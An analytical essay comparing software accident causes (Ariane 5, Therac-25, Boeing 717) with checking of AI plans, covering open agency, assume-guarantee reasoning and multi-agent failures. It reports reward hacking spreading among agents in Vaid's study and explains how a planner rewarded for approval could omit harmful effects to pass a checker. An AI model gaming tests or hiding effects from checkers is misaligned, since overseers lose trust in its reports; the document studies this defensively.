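An analyst could call the memory problem a requirements flaw, because the programmers made a false assumption about the hardware their software ran on. But the choice between 1s and 0s could also count as detailed design. If the controller had already been required to tolerate changed bits, the failure would lie in checking the design against that requirement.

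None of these descriptions covers the cracked solder joints. The same aircraft's left engine lost power about three weeks after the first incident, and a US crew reported another loss of power six days later. Inspectors found cracked joints on both channels each time, so correcting the memory problem alone would probably not have prevented either failure. The manufacturer changed the memory pattern and also modified the resistor mountings and the warning software.

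Johnson and Holloway concede that they examined one case in detail instead of surveying many. They consider it typical of a much larger class of accidents, but a single case cannot establish that. Some analysts might also exclude it from a count of software-related accidents because so much of the trouble was in the hardware, and excluding it would affect the percentage blamed on requirements.

### What investigators can find out

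However good the categories are, investigators need enough information to apply them. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a sample of 377 incident reports from open databases in aviation, road transport, rail, energy and other sectors. The reports rarely documented root causes, such as software faults or specification errors, in enough detail to show what had gone wrong in development.

The investigations into unintended acceleration in Toyota cars show how a diagnosis can change. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, investigators first blamed a fatal crash on floor mats and sticky pedals. NASA experts then tested and analysed the control system without reaching a conclusion. A third investigation reviewed the code and found defects in the software and safety architecture that were likely causes.

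Aircraft must carry flight data and voice recorders, but specialists have no comparable agreement about what software should record for investigators. Holloway and Johnson note in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that some systems save enough data to reconstruct the state of the computers at the time of an accident and others do not. This may bias the counts towards requirements flaws, because investigators can often reconstruct a missing requirement from documents years later, while a coding error that depends on timing may leave no trace.

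### Which check would have found it?

Distinguishing between kinds of flaw is still useful if it predicts which check would have found a given flaw. Ladkin, for example, considered the Ariane 5 fault a requirements error, so he recommended integrated testing "rather than testing narrowly against requirements".

An analyst can ask whether a competent person with only one part and its written specification could have found the flaw. That person could not have found the Ariane 5 flaw, because the specification left out the new trajectory, but could have found the Titan flaw if they had the constant's intended value. On the Boeing 717, repeatedly heating and cooling the circuit boards might have revealed the weak solder joints, but the memory problem would have been visible only if the specification dealt with changed bits.

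This question is less prone to hindsight bias than asking whether a requirement was missing, because it concerns documents that existed before the accident. Engineers can sometimes also run the missing check afterwards, as they did when they reproduced the Ariane failure in simulation.

Johnson and Holloway's warning still applies. A known fault is easier to find than an unknown one, so a test that finds the fault after an accident shows only that the test could have found it beforehand. It does not show that the flaw was the main cause because, as Ladkin points out, accidents usually have many necessary factors, and removing any one of them would have prevented the loss.

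### How local checks change the mix

A local check tests one part against its own specification, so it tends to catch coding errors but miss requirements and interface flaws. These flaws can therefore become the majority of the errors that remain after such checks, even if they were a small minority at first.

Suppose a project makes N errors. A share q of them are requirements or interface flaws, and the rest are coding errors. Local checks remove a fraction d_r of the requirements and interface flaws and a fraction d_c of the coding errors. The errors left are:

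Requirements and interface flaws: N × q(1 − d_r)

Coding errors: N × (1 − q)(1 − d_c)

To get the share of surviving errors that are requirements or interface flaws, divide their number by the total. N cancels out:

Surviving share = q(1 − d_r) / [q(1 − d_r) + (1 − q)(1 − d_c)]

If the checks were equally good at finding coding errors and requirements and interface flaws, the share of requirements and interface flaws would stay at q. It rises only when the checks remove a larger fraction of the coding errors.

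In an invented example with 1,000 errors and q = 0.2, 200 are requirements or interface flaws and 800 are coding errors. If d_r = 0.1, local checks remove 20 of the 200 flaws and leave 180. The table shows how the result depends on d_c.

| Coding errors removed (d_c) | Coding errors left | All errors left | Share that are requirements or interface flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 420 | 43% |
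| 90% | 80 | 260 | 69% |
| 98% | 16 | 196 | 92% |

With these numbers, requirements and interface flaws become the majority once the checks remove more than 77.5% of the coding errors. There are 180 of these flaws in every row, so their share rises only because fewer coding errors remain. The project with a 92% share has less than half as many errors left as the project with a 43% share. A high percentage may therefore reflect good checking of code rather than unusually poor requirements work.

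A removal rate of 98% is ambitious but may be achievable. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate by Jones and Olivier Bonsignour that systematic inspection, automated code analysis and systematic testing can together remove up to 99% of defects. This figure is an upper limit and is not specific to coding errors. If the same methods also removed most requirements flaws, d_r would be far above 0.1 and the shift would be smaller.

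Lutz's results are consistent with this filtering effect, because the errors she studied were found in late testing. The AT&T results are harder to reconcile with it. Developers there had reviewed the code and tested individual units before the project began recording faults, but coding problems still outnumbered requirements problems by almost four to one. Perhaps few of the original errors involved requirements, or the early checks missed many coding errors.

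The project's records cannot settle this, because nobody tracked the faults found in the earlier stages. Perry and Stieg recommended collecting such data throughout development. Testing the filtering effect directly would require fault counts from before and after the same checks, sorted into the same categories.

The formula also leaves out checks that are not local. Early reviews of requirements, like those on the large NASA mission, let fewer requirements flaws survive, and coding errors can then be the majority. The formula counts errors rather than accidents, so it would predict the causes of accidents only if every surviving error were equally likely to lead to one.

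The claim that requirements and interface flaws dominate is therefore easiest to defend for errors that survive good local checking. The evidence does not support it for software errors in general. If code checks are weak or requirements reviews are unusually good, it may not hold for accidents either.

### Therac-25: coding errors that did the harm

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. According to *An Investigation of Therac 25 Accidents* (1993), the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Prokop lists four deaths and two lasting injuries in her table and classifies the case as a programming error rather than absent code.

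*Software Horror Stories*, an online list of software failures, attributes several of the deaths to a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order or timing of simultaneous tasks. If an operator corrected the type of treatment quickly enough, one part of the Therac-25's software used the old setting while another used the new one. The machine could then fire a beam strong enough for X-ray treatment without the required metal target in its path.

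Local checks can easily miss a race condition, because each task may work correctly when tested alone. In Perry and Stieg's survey, developers rated race conditions the hardest type of fault to find. They could reproduce only 12% of them at will, compared with about two-thirds of all design and coding faults. A single value of d_c doesn't capture this variation, since checks may catch almost every typing mistake but few timing errors. Perry and Stieg also counted race conditions as interface faults, so their definition would reverse the Therac-25's classification and make it an interface case.

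The coding errors were so dangerous partly because of decisions about the whole system. Leveson explains in *Safeware* that the earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. The Therac-25 relied more on software for these functions. An independent interlock could have protected the patients even if nobody had found the race condition. In a later retrospective, quoted in Embedded Artistry's *Historical Software Accidents and Errors*, Leveson wrote that accidents usually combine technical, human, organisational and regulatory factors.

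## What does checking each step of an AI plan against its intent prove?

Steps of a plan that each work alone can still cause harm together, just as the Therac-25's tasks could harm a patient when they ran together. Several researchers want advanced AI systems to work from written plans that people, or other AI systems, can inspect before anyone acts on them. In the simplest version of this safeguard, a checker judges separately whether each step would have the effect that the plan lists for it. The researchers also propose other checks, which have to cover whatever this one can't prove by itself.

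### Separate systems for planning and acting

Eric Drexler (2023), in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts two ways of using powerful AI. A "unitary agent" makes its own plans, possibly in a form that nobody can read, and carries them out to reach its own goals. In an "open agency", different systems do different parts of the work, much like the departments of a large organisation. A later essay by Drexler, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes four roles:

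- Generative models compete to propose plans and to criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

One very capable model could fill several of these roles. Drexler does not expect people to follow all the reasoning that leads to a plan, and accepts in comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, that models may exchange unreadable messages while they draft and test a proposal. The proposal itself is readable at a basic level because it calls for concrete actions, and evaluators should favour proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. Evaluators therefore depend heavily on how a planner describes its own plan.

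In Drexler's model, people already check whole plans when they compare rival plans and revise the chosen one as results come in. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, also describes design systems that simulate each candidate design and score it against objectives and constraints, including unstated constraints. Other systems in the report inform users and regulators of possible risks, failure modes and "perverse consequences", and continue monitoring for them after deployment.

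In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that trustworthy results come from how tasks and oversight fit together, and don't require every component to be reliable. This approach is almost the opposite of relying on local checks. It also makes the connections between components more important, and those connections are where Mars Climate Orbiter and Starliner went wrong.

A related proposal does nearly all its checking on the system as a whole. David Dalrymple (davidad) sketched it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* and has since largely replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI. According to *Gaia Network, a Practical Incremental Pathway to Open Agency*, the design uses advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers then train an AI system inside the simulation and formally verify that it respects broad human preferences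 and avoids catastrophes.

Readers of Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model* raised two objections that bear on plan checking. One commenter argued that a system can drift in a bad direction even if all its components behave well, as a company of decent people sometimes does. The second objection was that making every component understandable would still leave the task of understanding the whole system.

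Another commenter calculated that choosing among finished plans gives people little control over their contents. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys about 32 bits about what people want, while a single plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bits. People can reject bad plans by comparing them, but most of the details in the plan they choose will be whatever the planner happened to write. One reason to check the steps is that someone has to examine those details.

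### Supervising the process

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, argues more broadly for judging AI systems by how they work instead of by their results. It gives the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on which decisions made money, or train it to suggest actions that a well-informed person would approve in advance. The second method works even when results take decades to appear, and it leaves no measure of results for the system to manipulate. Ought calls this "safety by construction".

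Ought's ideal is close to local checking, because developers would optimise each component for its own role. But Ought also treats how the components fit together as part of what a supervisor has to judge. For example, it notes that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and the plan for deploying them were well understood.

The best-known experiment on step-by-step supervision, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), involved mathematics. People labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by an OpenAI model. The researchers used these labels to train one grader to estimate whether each step is correct, and trained another only on whether final answers were right. Each grader then chose the solution it rated highest out of 100 for each of 234 recent exam and competition questions. The step grader chose a correct solution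 for 72.9% of the questions and the answer grader for 63.8%. The graders were trained on different data, but step supervision also did better in smaller experiments that trained both on the same solutions.

The researchers scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were correct. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the score is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This makes sense for mathematics, where a chain of valid steps leads to a valid answer and a later step can't make an earlier one false. But in a plan, each action changes the conditions in which the others take effect. Unlike a correct solution to an algebra problem, a plan can also do damage while achieving its goal.

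*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines step supervision so that the reward for a step can depend on the problem and on every step up to that point. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that graders of this kind can still overlook where an unfinished solution is heading. Even a fully readable step may be hard to judge. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that deciding whether a step is valid may take human experts or a formal proof.

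### What a local check leaves unproved

Suppose a plan has n steps. For step i, let aᵢ be its assumptions, sᵢ its action and eᵢ its stated intent. A successful local check establishes that:

aᵢ ∧ sᵢ ⇒ eᵢ

Checking a step against its intent shows that if the assumptions hold and someone carries out the action, the intended effect follows. The stated intent serves as the step's specification, so the check resembles P ⇒ S in Jackson and Zave's model.

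Let G be the goal of the plan, and let fᵢ be everything that step i causes, whether or not the plan mentions it. Even if all n local checks succeed, three things remain unproved, and earlier accidents illustrate each of them.

| What remains unproved | In symbols | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold when each step runs | Every aᵢ is true at the time of step i | Ariane 5's guidance software relied on the flight path of Ariane 4 |
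| The intended effects together achieve the goal | e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₙ ⇒ G | Mars Polar Lander's software could meet its written requirements and still shut down the engines too early |
| All the effects together cause no harm | f₁ ∧ … ∧ fₙ ⇒ no harm | Switching off SOHO's gyroscope reduced wear but disabled part of its emergency mode |

The last two also depend on facts about the plan's surroundings, which the formulas leave out for simplicity, and the formulas also leave out time. An assumption may be true when the checker examines it but false a week later when the step runs, and a later step may undo an effect the goal depends on.

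More accurate local checks would not fill any of these gaps.

### Three safe changes to a water supply

An invented example shows how a plan can pass every local check and still be dangerous. A town's water tank holds 6,000 cubic metres. People use 4,000 cubic metres during the day, and pumps running day and night keep the tank full. A backup pipe links the town to a neighbouring supply. To fight a large fire, the fire service needs either 1,200 cubic metres in the tank or the backup pipe open.

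The town asks an AI planner to cut costs and catch up on maintenance. The planner proposes three steps:

- Step A runs the pumps only at night, to use cheaper electricity.
- Step B lowers the full level of the tank to 5,000 cubic metres, so that water spends less time standing in it.
- Step C closes the backup link, so that a crew can repair it.

Each step would achieve its stated intent. The table shows what happens to the fire supply under every combination of steps.

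| Steps in effect | Lowest level during the day (cubic metres) | Backup link | Enough water for a fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | Open | Yes |
| A | 2,000 | Open | Yes |
| B | 5,000 | Open | Yes |
| C | 6,000 | Closed | Yes |
| A and B | 1,000 | Open | Yes |
| A and C | 2,000 | Closed | Yes |
| B and C | 5,000 | Closed | Yes |
| A, B and C | 1,000 | Closed | No |

Steps A and B together bring the tank below the fire reserve, but the open link makes up the shortfall. Closing the link is safe unless both A and B are in effect. With all three steps, the tank falls to 5,000 − 4,000 = 1,000 cubic metres, 200 below the reserve, and the town has no backup.

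A checker who tested every step and every pair of steps would find nothing wrong. Testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical, since a plan with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. But the checker doesn't need to test each group separately. One calculation of the water level and the state of the link under the complete plan would reveal the problem, as would a simulation of the kind Drexler describes. A grader who judged step C in light of steps A and B could also find it. These methods work only if someone has told the checker what the fire service needs. Without that requirement, a simulation would show cheaper water and a repaired pipe but would not flag a problem.

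Monitoring might not reveal the problem either. If people use water at a steady rate over a 16-hour day, the tank is below 1,200 cubic metres for only the last 48 minutes. If the pumps then refill it steadily over eight hours, they restore the reserve in the first 24 minutes. The town is at risk for 72 minutes a day, and unless a large fire starts in that time, the plan will appear to be working by everything the operators measure.

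### When local checks are enough

Someone could object that this example describes step C carelessly. Closing a backup supply is safe only if the main supply is sufficient, so step C should have listed the assumption that the tank holds at least 1,200 cubic metres. If every step listed everything it needs and everything it changes, a checker could examine the steps separately and then compare the lists.

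This is the best reply to the water-tank example, and substantial mathematics supports it. Computer scientists use the method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to prove that a system made of many parts behaves correctly without analysing all the parts at once. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines the basic statement as a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P.

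Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993) gives a general principle for combining such statements. A system meets its overall guarantee, given an assumption about its environment, if three conditions hold:

1. The guarantees of the components together imply the overall guarantee.
2. The guarantees of the components, with the assumption about the environment, make every component's own assumption true.
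3. Each component meets its own guarantee whenever its own assumption is true.

Only condition 3 is a local check. Condition 2 "discharges" the assumptions by showing that something in the system or its environment makes them true. Condition 1 shows that the parts together provide the overall guarantee. If that guarantee includes avoiding harm, the three conditions together cover everything that local checks alone leave unproved.

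The method works as intended at the water tank. Step A's declared effect is that the level falls by 4,000 cubic metres during the day, and step B's is a full level of 5,000. Step C depends on the level never dropping below 1,200. The checker subtracts 4,000 from 5,000, gets 1,000, and rejects the plan. It can also show that the town could fix the plan by postponing one of the steps until the crew has repaired the link, or by lowering the full level only to 5,200.

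The checker has to compare the declarations over the whole period of the plan. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes contracts in which a component may rely on its assumption and must keep its guarantee at every time step. Comparing only the morning levels would have missed the evening shortage.

### Promises that depend on each other

Abadi and Lamport noticed that their principle is circular, because each component's guarantee depends on the other components keeping theirs. *A Logical View of Composition* shows that a simple form of the principle is not valid in general. Suppose two contractors each promise to start work if the other ever does. Both keep their promises even if neither ever starts.

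The circular dependence is harmless for some of what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Suppose one operator promises to keep the tank above the reserve as long as the link is open, and another promises to keep the link open as long as the tank is above the reserve. If both conditions hold at the start and each promise covers at least one moment longer than the condition it depends on, neither operator can be the first to break a promise, so both conditions hold indefinitely.

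*Conjoining Specifications* explains that a plain "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" can excuse a component that breaks its guarantee before anyone else does anything wrong. A crew could close the link on Monday and be excused on Tuesday, when the tank runs low and the condition for keeping the link open no longer holds. The stronger rule prevents this by requiring the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption.

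A failed proof does not mean that a plan is unsafe. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, found that several circular rules are incomplete, so they cannot prove some properties that systems do have. They also constructed a complete rule. A checker that used one of the incomplete rules might reject safe plans, and people under pressure to get work done might then start overriding it.

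The method may also take more effort than checking the whole system directly. Lamport came to doubt its practical value and titled a later paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, though he still discusses when splitting a proof is worthwhile. It clearly isn't worthwhile for three changes to a water tank, but a plan with thousands of steps written by many systems may be impractical to analyse all at once.

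### What nobody declared

Assume-guarantee reasoning answers the objection that safe steps can make an unsafe plan. If every relevant effect is listed and a checker has proved every assumption, sound checks of each step are enough to show that the plan is safe. But it is hard to know whether the lists of assumptions and effects are complete.

Suppose the planner did not know that firefighters rely on the link. Step C would then have no assumption about the water level, and the overall guarantee would cover only cost, maintenance and household supply. Every proof would succeed and be correct, but the town would still have too little water to fight a fire.

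Formal tools cannot fill in such an omission, because they work with quantities that someone has already named. *Pacti* (2023), for example, describes a tool for combining assume-guarantee contracts, whose assumptions and guarantees are constraints on a given set of variables. If the set doesn't include the fire reserve, no contract can include it.

A checker also normally assumes that a step changes only what its declaration lists. Without this assumption it could prove almost nothing, because it couldn't rule out, for example, that repairing a pipe also empties the tank. But if someone forgets to list an effect, the checker assumes that the effect doesn't happen.

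Small omission rates add up in long plans. If a plan has 100 steps with five relevant effects each, and the planner has a 99.9% chance of listing each effect, the chance that it omits none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, assuming omissions are independent. Most omissions would probably be harmless, but proving the listed effects more rigorously would not raise that 61%.

In a computer system, engineers can sometimes enforce a declaration instead of trusting it. If the declaration for a step lists one file to change, the system can deny the step access to all the others. The town could put a lock on the link's valve that opens only for someone with approval from the fire service. Enforcement works well for direct effects on things that someone has thought to protect, but less well for indirect effects. The pump operator in step A has permission to use the pumps, and the shortage arises later, when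 people turn on their taps.

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes good use of what people know, but only after someone has written it into the declarations, and that step failed on Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander.

### A planner that learns what passes

So far, the omissions have been accidental. They could become more common if developers select or train a planner for getting plans approved, because each effect a plan declares gives the checker another possible reason to reject it.

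Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, and 100 of them contain a harmful combination like the one at the tank. In 90 of those, the planner declares the relevant effects, so the checker rejects the plan. In the other 10, it leaves out a relevant effect, so the checker approves them along with the 900 harmless plans. About 1% of the approved plans are harmful, and all of those omit a relevant effect.

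Suppose developers reward the planner for approved plans. It becomes more likely to write plans like the ones that passed, and the number of harmful plans with omissions rises from 10 to 50 out of 100. The checker then approves 950 plans, of which 50, or about 5%, are harmful. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The developers would see rejections fall from 90 to 50 and might conclude that the planner had improved.

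Drexler warns in his Future of Humanity Institute report that an AI adviser optimised to produce results will tend to distort its account of costs, benefits and risks so that people accept its advice. He proposes scoring advice by what would happen if people followed it, regardless of whether they do, so that an adviser gains nothing by making a proposal more persuasive. This removes one reason to hide a risk, but the reason returns if the score also depends on a checker's approval. The scoring also can't help with risks that the adviser doesn't know about.

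Experiments in mathematics give some grounds for optimism. Lightman and colleagues let their step grader choose from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and its lead over the answer grader grew with the number of solutions. The step grader therefore remained useful even when it had many solutions to search for a high score. But they deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions to satisfy the grader, which would have been a harder test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards for individual steps are easier to exploit than rewards for final answers if developers specify them badly.

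The math problems also had known answers, which Lightman and colleagues used to find solutions that the grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The grader must have misjudged at least one step in each, so they had people label those solutions to improve the grader. A town has no known answer to check its approved water plan against, so it would learn about the missing fire rule only if someone noticed it or a fire broke out.

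An open agency would try to find such omissions by using several critics with different training and goals. A planner's rivals would have a reason to look for weaknesses in its proposal, and just one critic that knew about the fire service could expose the problem. This is an advantage over a single checker that reads only what the planner declares.

However, some of Drexler's measures against collusion could make the critics less effective. To stop AI systems from conspiring, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* recommends limiting communication between them and training each one mainly on information relevant to its task. Poor communication between teams also caused most of the safety-related interface faults in Lutz's study. Developers could reduce this problem by giving critics more information than planners, or by letting critics question people outside the project. At the water tank, at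 least one critic would need to see all three steps and know how much water the fire service requires.

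## Do AI systems fail in the same places?

Formally verified software is the closest real case to a plan whose steps have all passed their checks, because its developers prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. Researchers have found the remaining bugs mostly in the specifications and at the edges of the proved code, which roughly matches the pattern from spacecraft. The evidence from AI agents and driverless cars is more mixed.

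### Bugs in software with a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research prototypes keep copies of the same data on several servers, and their developers had proved that the servers follow the protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the network and disk during tests, and checking for bugs known from similar systems.

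| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server expected one read from the network to return a client's whole request, and crashed when it got only part |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the code had passed |
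| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Proved protocol code | 0 | None |

Many of the shim bugs were interface flaws. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a method that could lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. Other shim bugs look more like ordinary coding errors that no proof covered. Verdi's recovery code erased the old backup of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data.

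Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, but a bank relying on it might have made the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee. Accident investigators have also argued about whether an unwritten need counts as a requirement.

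The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so the zero in the table is informative. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But the locations of the bugs match the filtering effect, because a proof removes nearly all coding errors from the code it covers.

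Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are a small sample, but other verified software shows a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examines a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. All the known problems were in its specification or its unverified parts. The compiler also had far fewer bugs than ordinary ones, so the proofs greatly improved it as well as changing which errors remained.

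*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes specification bugs that survived for years. In one case, a faulty stand-in for a function hid an error in a specification, much as Boeing's stand-in for a thruster controller hid the wrong mapping on Starliner. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), the IronSpec project found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which would have let an incorrect program pass verification.

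### When a model writes the specification too

Human experts wrote the specifications for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Language models can now write a program, its specification and the material needed for a proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) asked what "verified" means for such programs. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can give a function a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true when the function finishes. Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks other properties, such as whether the function finishes, but it has no general statement of the right result to prove.

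The researchers reproduced another team's method with the model Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of problems, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition of that second kind.

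The 99.1% figure is not the share of programs proved to do their job, but these numbers also do not mean that 98% of the programs were wrong. A postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate specification, and the model was following its instructions, because the example it was given had no postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions never refer to the specification. Among the programs it verified, 11.5% on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 then passes verification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The researchers did not trace every failure to a weak specification, and some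 may have had other causes, such as an error in translating the verified program into another language.

A model that writes both the specification and the program can misread the task and make the same mistake in each. The two may then match even though both are wrong, as happened with the Mars Climate Orbiter program and the reference answer used to test it.

*Re:Form* (2025) breaks down 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny. In 60 of them (52%), the specification was weaker than the correct one, and the program often passed verification anyway. In 51 (44%), the verifier could not complete the proof. The other four had specifications that required almost nothing. The verifier's local check therefore stopped nearly half of these failures. Finding the weak specifications required comparing them with a correct one, which is not available for a new task.

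### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or searching the web. Developers often combine several agents and give them roles such as planner, programmer and tester. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven such systems. Human experts examined records of the agents' work and identified 14 types of failure. When the experts labelled records independently, their agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language model to label 1,642 records with the same failure types.

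About 44% of the failures fell under system design, which includes problems with specifications. Another 32% fell under coordination between agents, and 24% under verification, such as missing or incorrect checks. The first two groups make up about three-quarters of the failures, but these were not necessarily all caused by requirements and interface flaws, because system design covers more than specifications.

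The individual types of failure do not support that sum. The system design group includes agents that repeated completed steps (about 16% of all failures) and agents that disobeyed their task (12%). The instruction may have been good in both cases, so these failures resemble coding errors. The coordination group includes agents whose actions did not match their own reasoning (13%), which can happen without any misunderstanding between agents. Removing these three types, which make up about 41% of all failures, leaves about 17% for system design and 19% for coordination, or 36% together.

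Local checks can catch many such simple execution errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, an agent system that had done unusually badly with a fairly small model. On three sets of questions, 22% to 57% of its failures occurred because an agent did not reply in the required format, which a few lines of code can detect. Stronger models probably make this mistake less often, so the share of harder failures may grow as models improve.

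*MAESTRO* (2026) classifies 75% of the failures in its tests as silent, meaning that the agents finished without an error message and gave a plausible but unusable answer. Prokop found much the same in aerospace, where software usually produced wrong output instead of stopping. *MAESTRO* also compared several AI models as judges of what had gone wrong, and they sometimes disagreed about the same failure. This is a reason to be cautious about percentages based on a model's labels, including those from Cemri and colleagues.

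Some of the agents' own checks were too narrow. In ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company, the checking agents tended to look only for superficial problems, such as code that didn't compile. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall objective, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points. This suggests that some failures occurred because the existing checks didn't compare the work with that objective.

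The organisation of a team also affects how it fails. The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep private information. Its list of failure types does not include step repetition, the most common failure in the shared systems. Some types have counterparts in both settings, such as "detection without consequence", which also describes what happened when an engineer noticed the Titan's wrong roll rates before launch. Others are new, such as an agent having a useful capability that its teammates never discover. Separating agents, as Drexler recommends to prevent collusion, may therefore replace some execution errors with interface flaws.

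A single percentage for each cause may not be the right measure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Leveson listed the assumption that a part behaves the same alone as in the whole system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something close to this for AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning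 the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. In most experiments, an automatic system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
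| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have expected about one in 14 to cheat. In the team, with the same model and the same rule, almost all the agents that saw a cheat get accepted broke the rule.

One explanation is that the word "accepted" was an interface flaw. In the automatic system, it meant that the code had passed the visible tests, but agents seem to have taken it to mean that the method was allowed. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The word had an effect even when there was no cheat to copy. After reading that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence.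 But the record also showed agents a working method, which probably explains why many copied cheats that had been rejected.

The AI reviewer checked individual submissions well, approving only one of 172 cheats, but it did not stop the behaviour from spreading. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. A reviewer that examined those 59 agents' work would presumably reject most of it, so the check could still protect the finished product.

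It is unclear how often agents would copy each other's cheating outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on the same model. The effect also depends on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

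Every cheating agent also broke a rule it had been given. The requirement was neither missing nor wrong, so this is an execution error by the definitions used for conventional software. Working in a team made the error far more common than tests of single agents would have suggested.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Driverless cars show how AI behaves around people who are not part of the system. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo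 then paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Arizona, Texas and Florida.

Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from driving into closed ramps and lanes under construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed the defect to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

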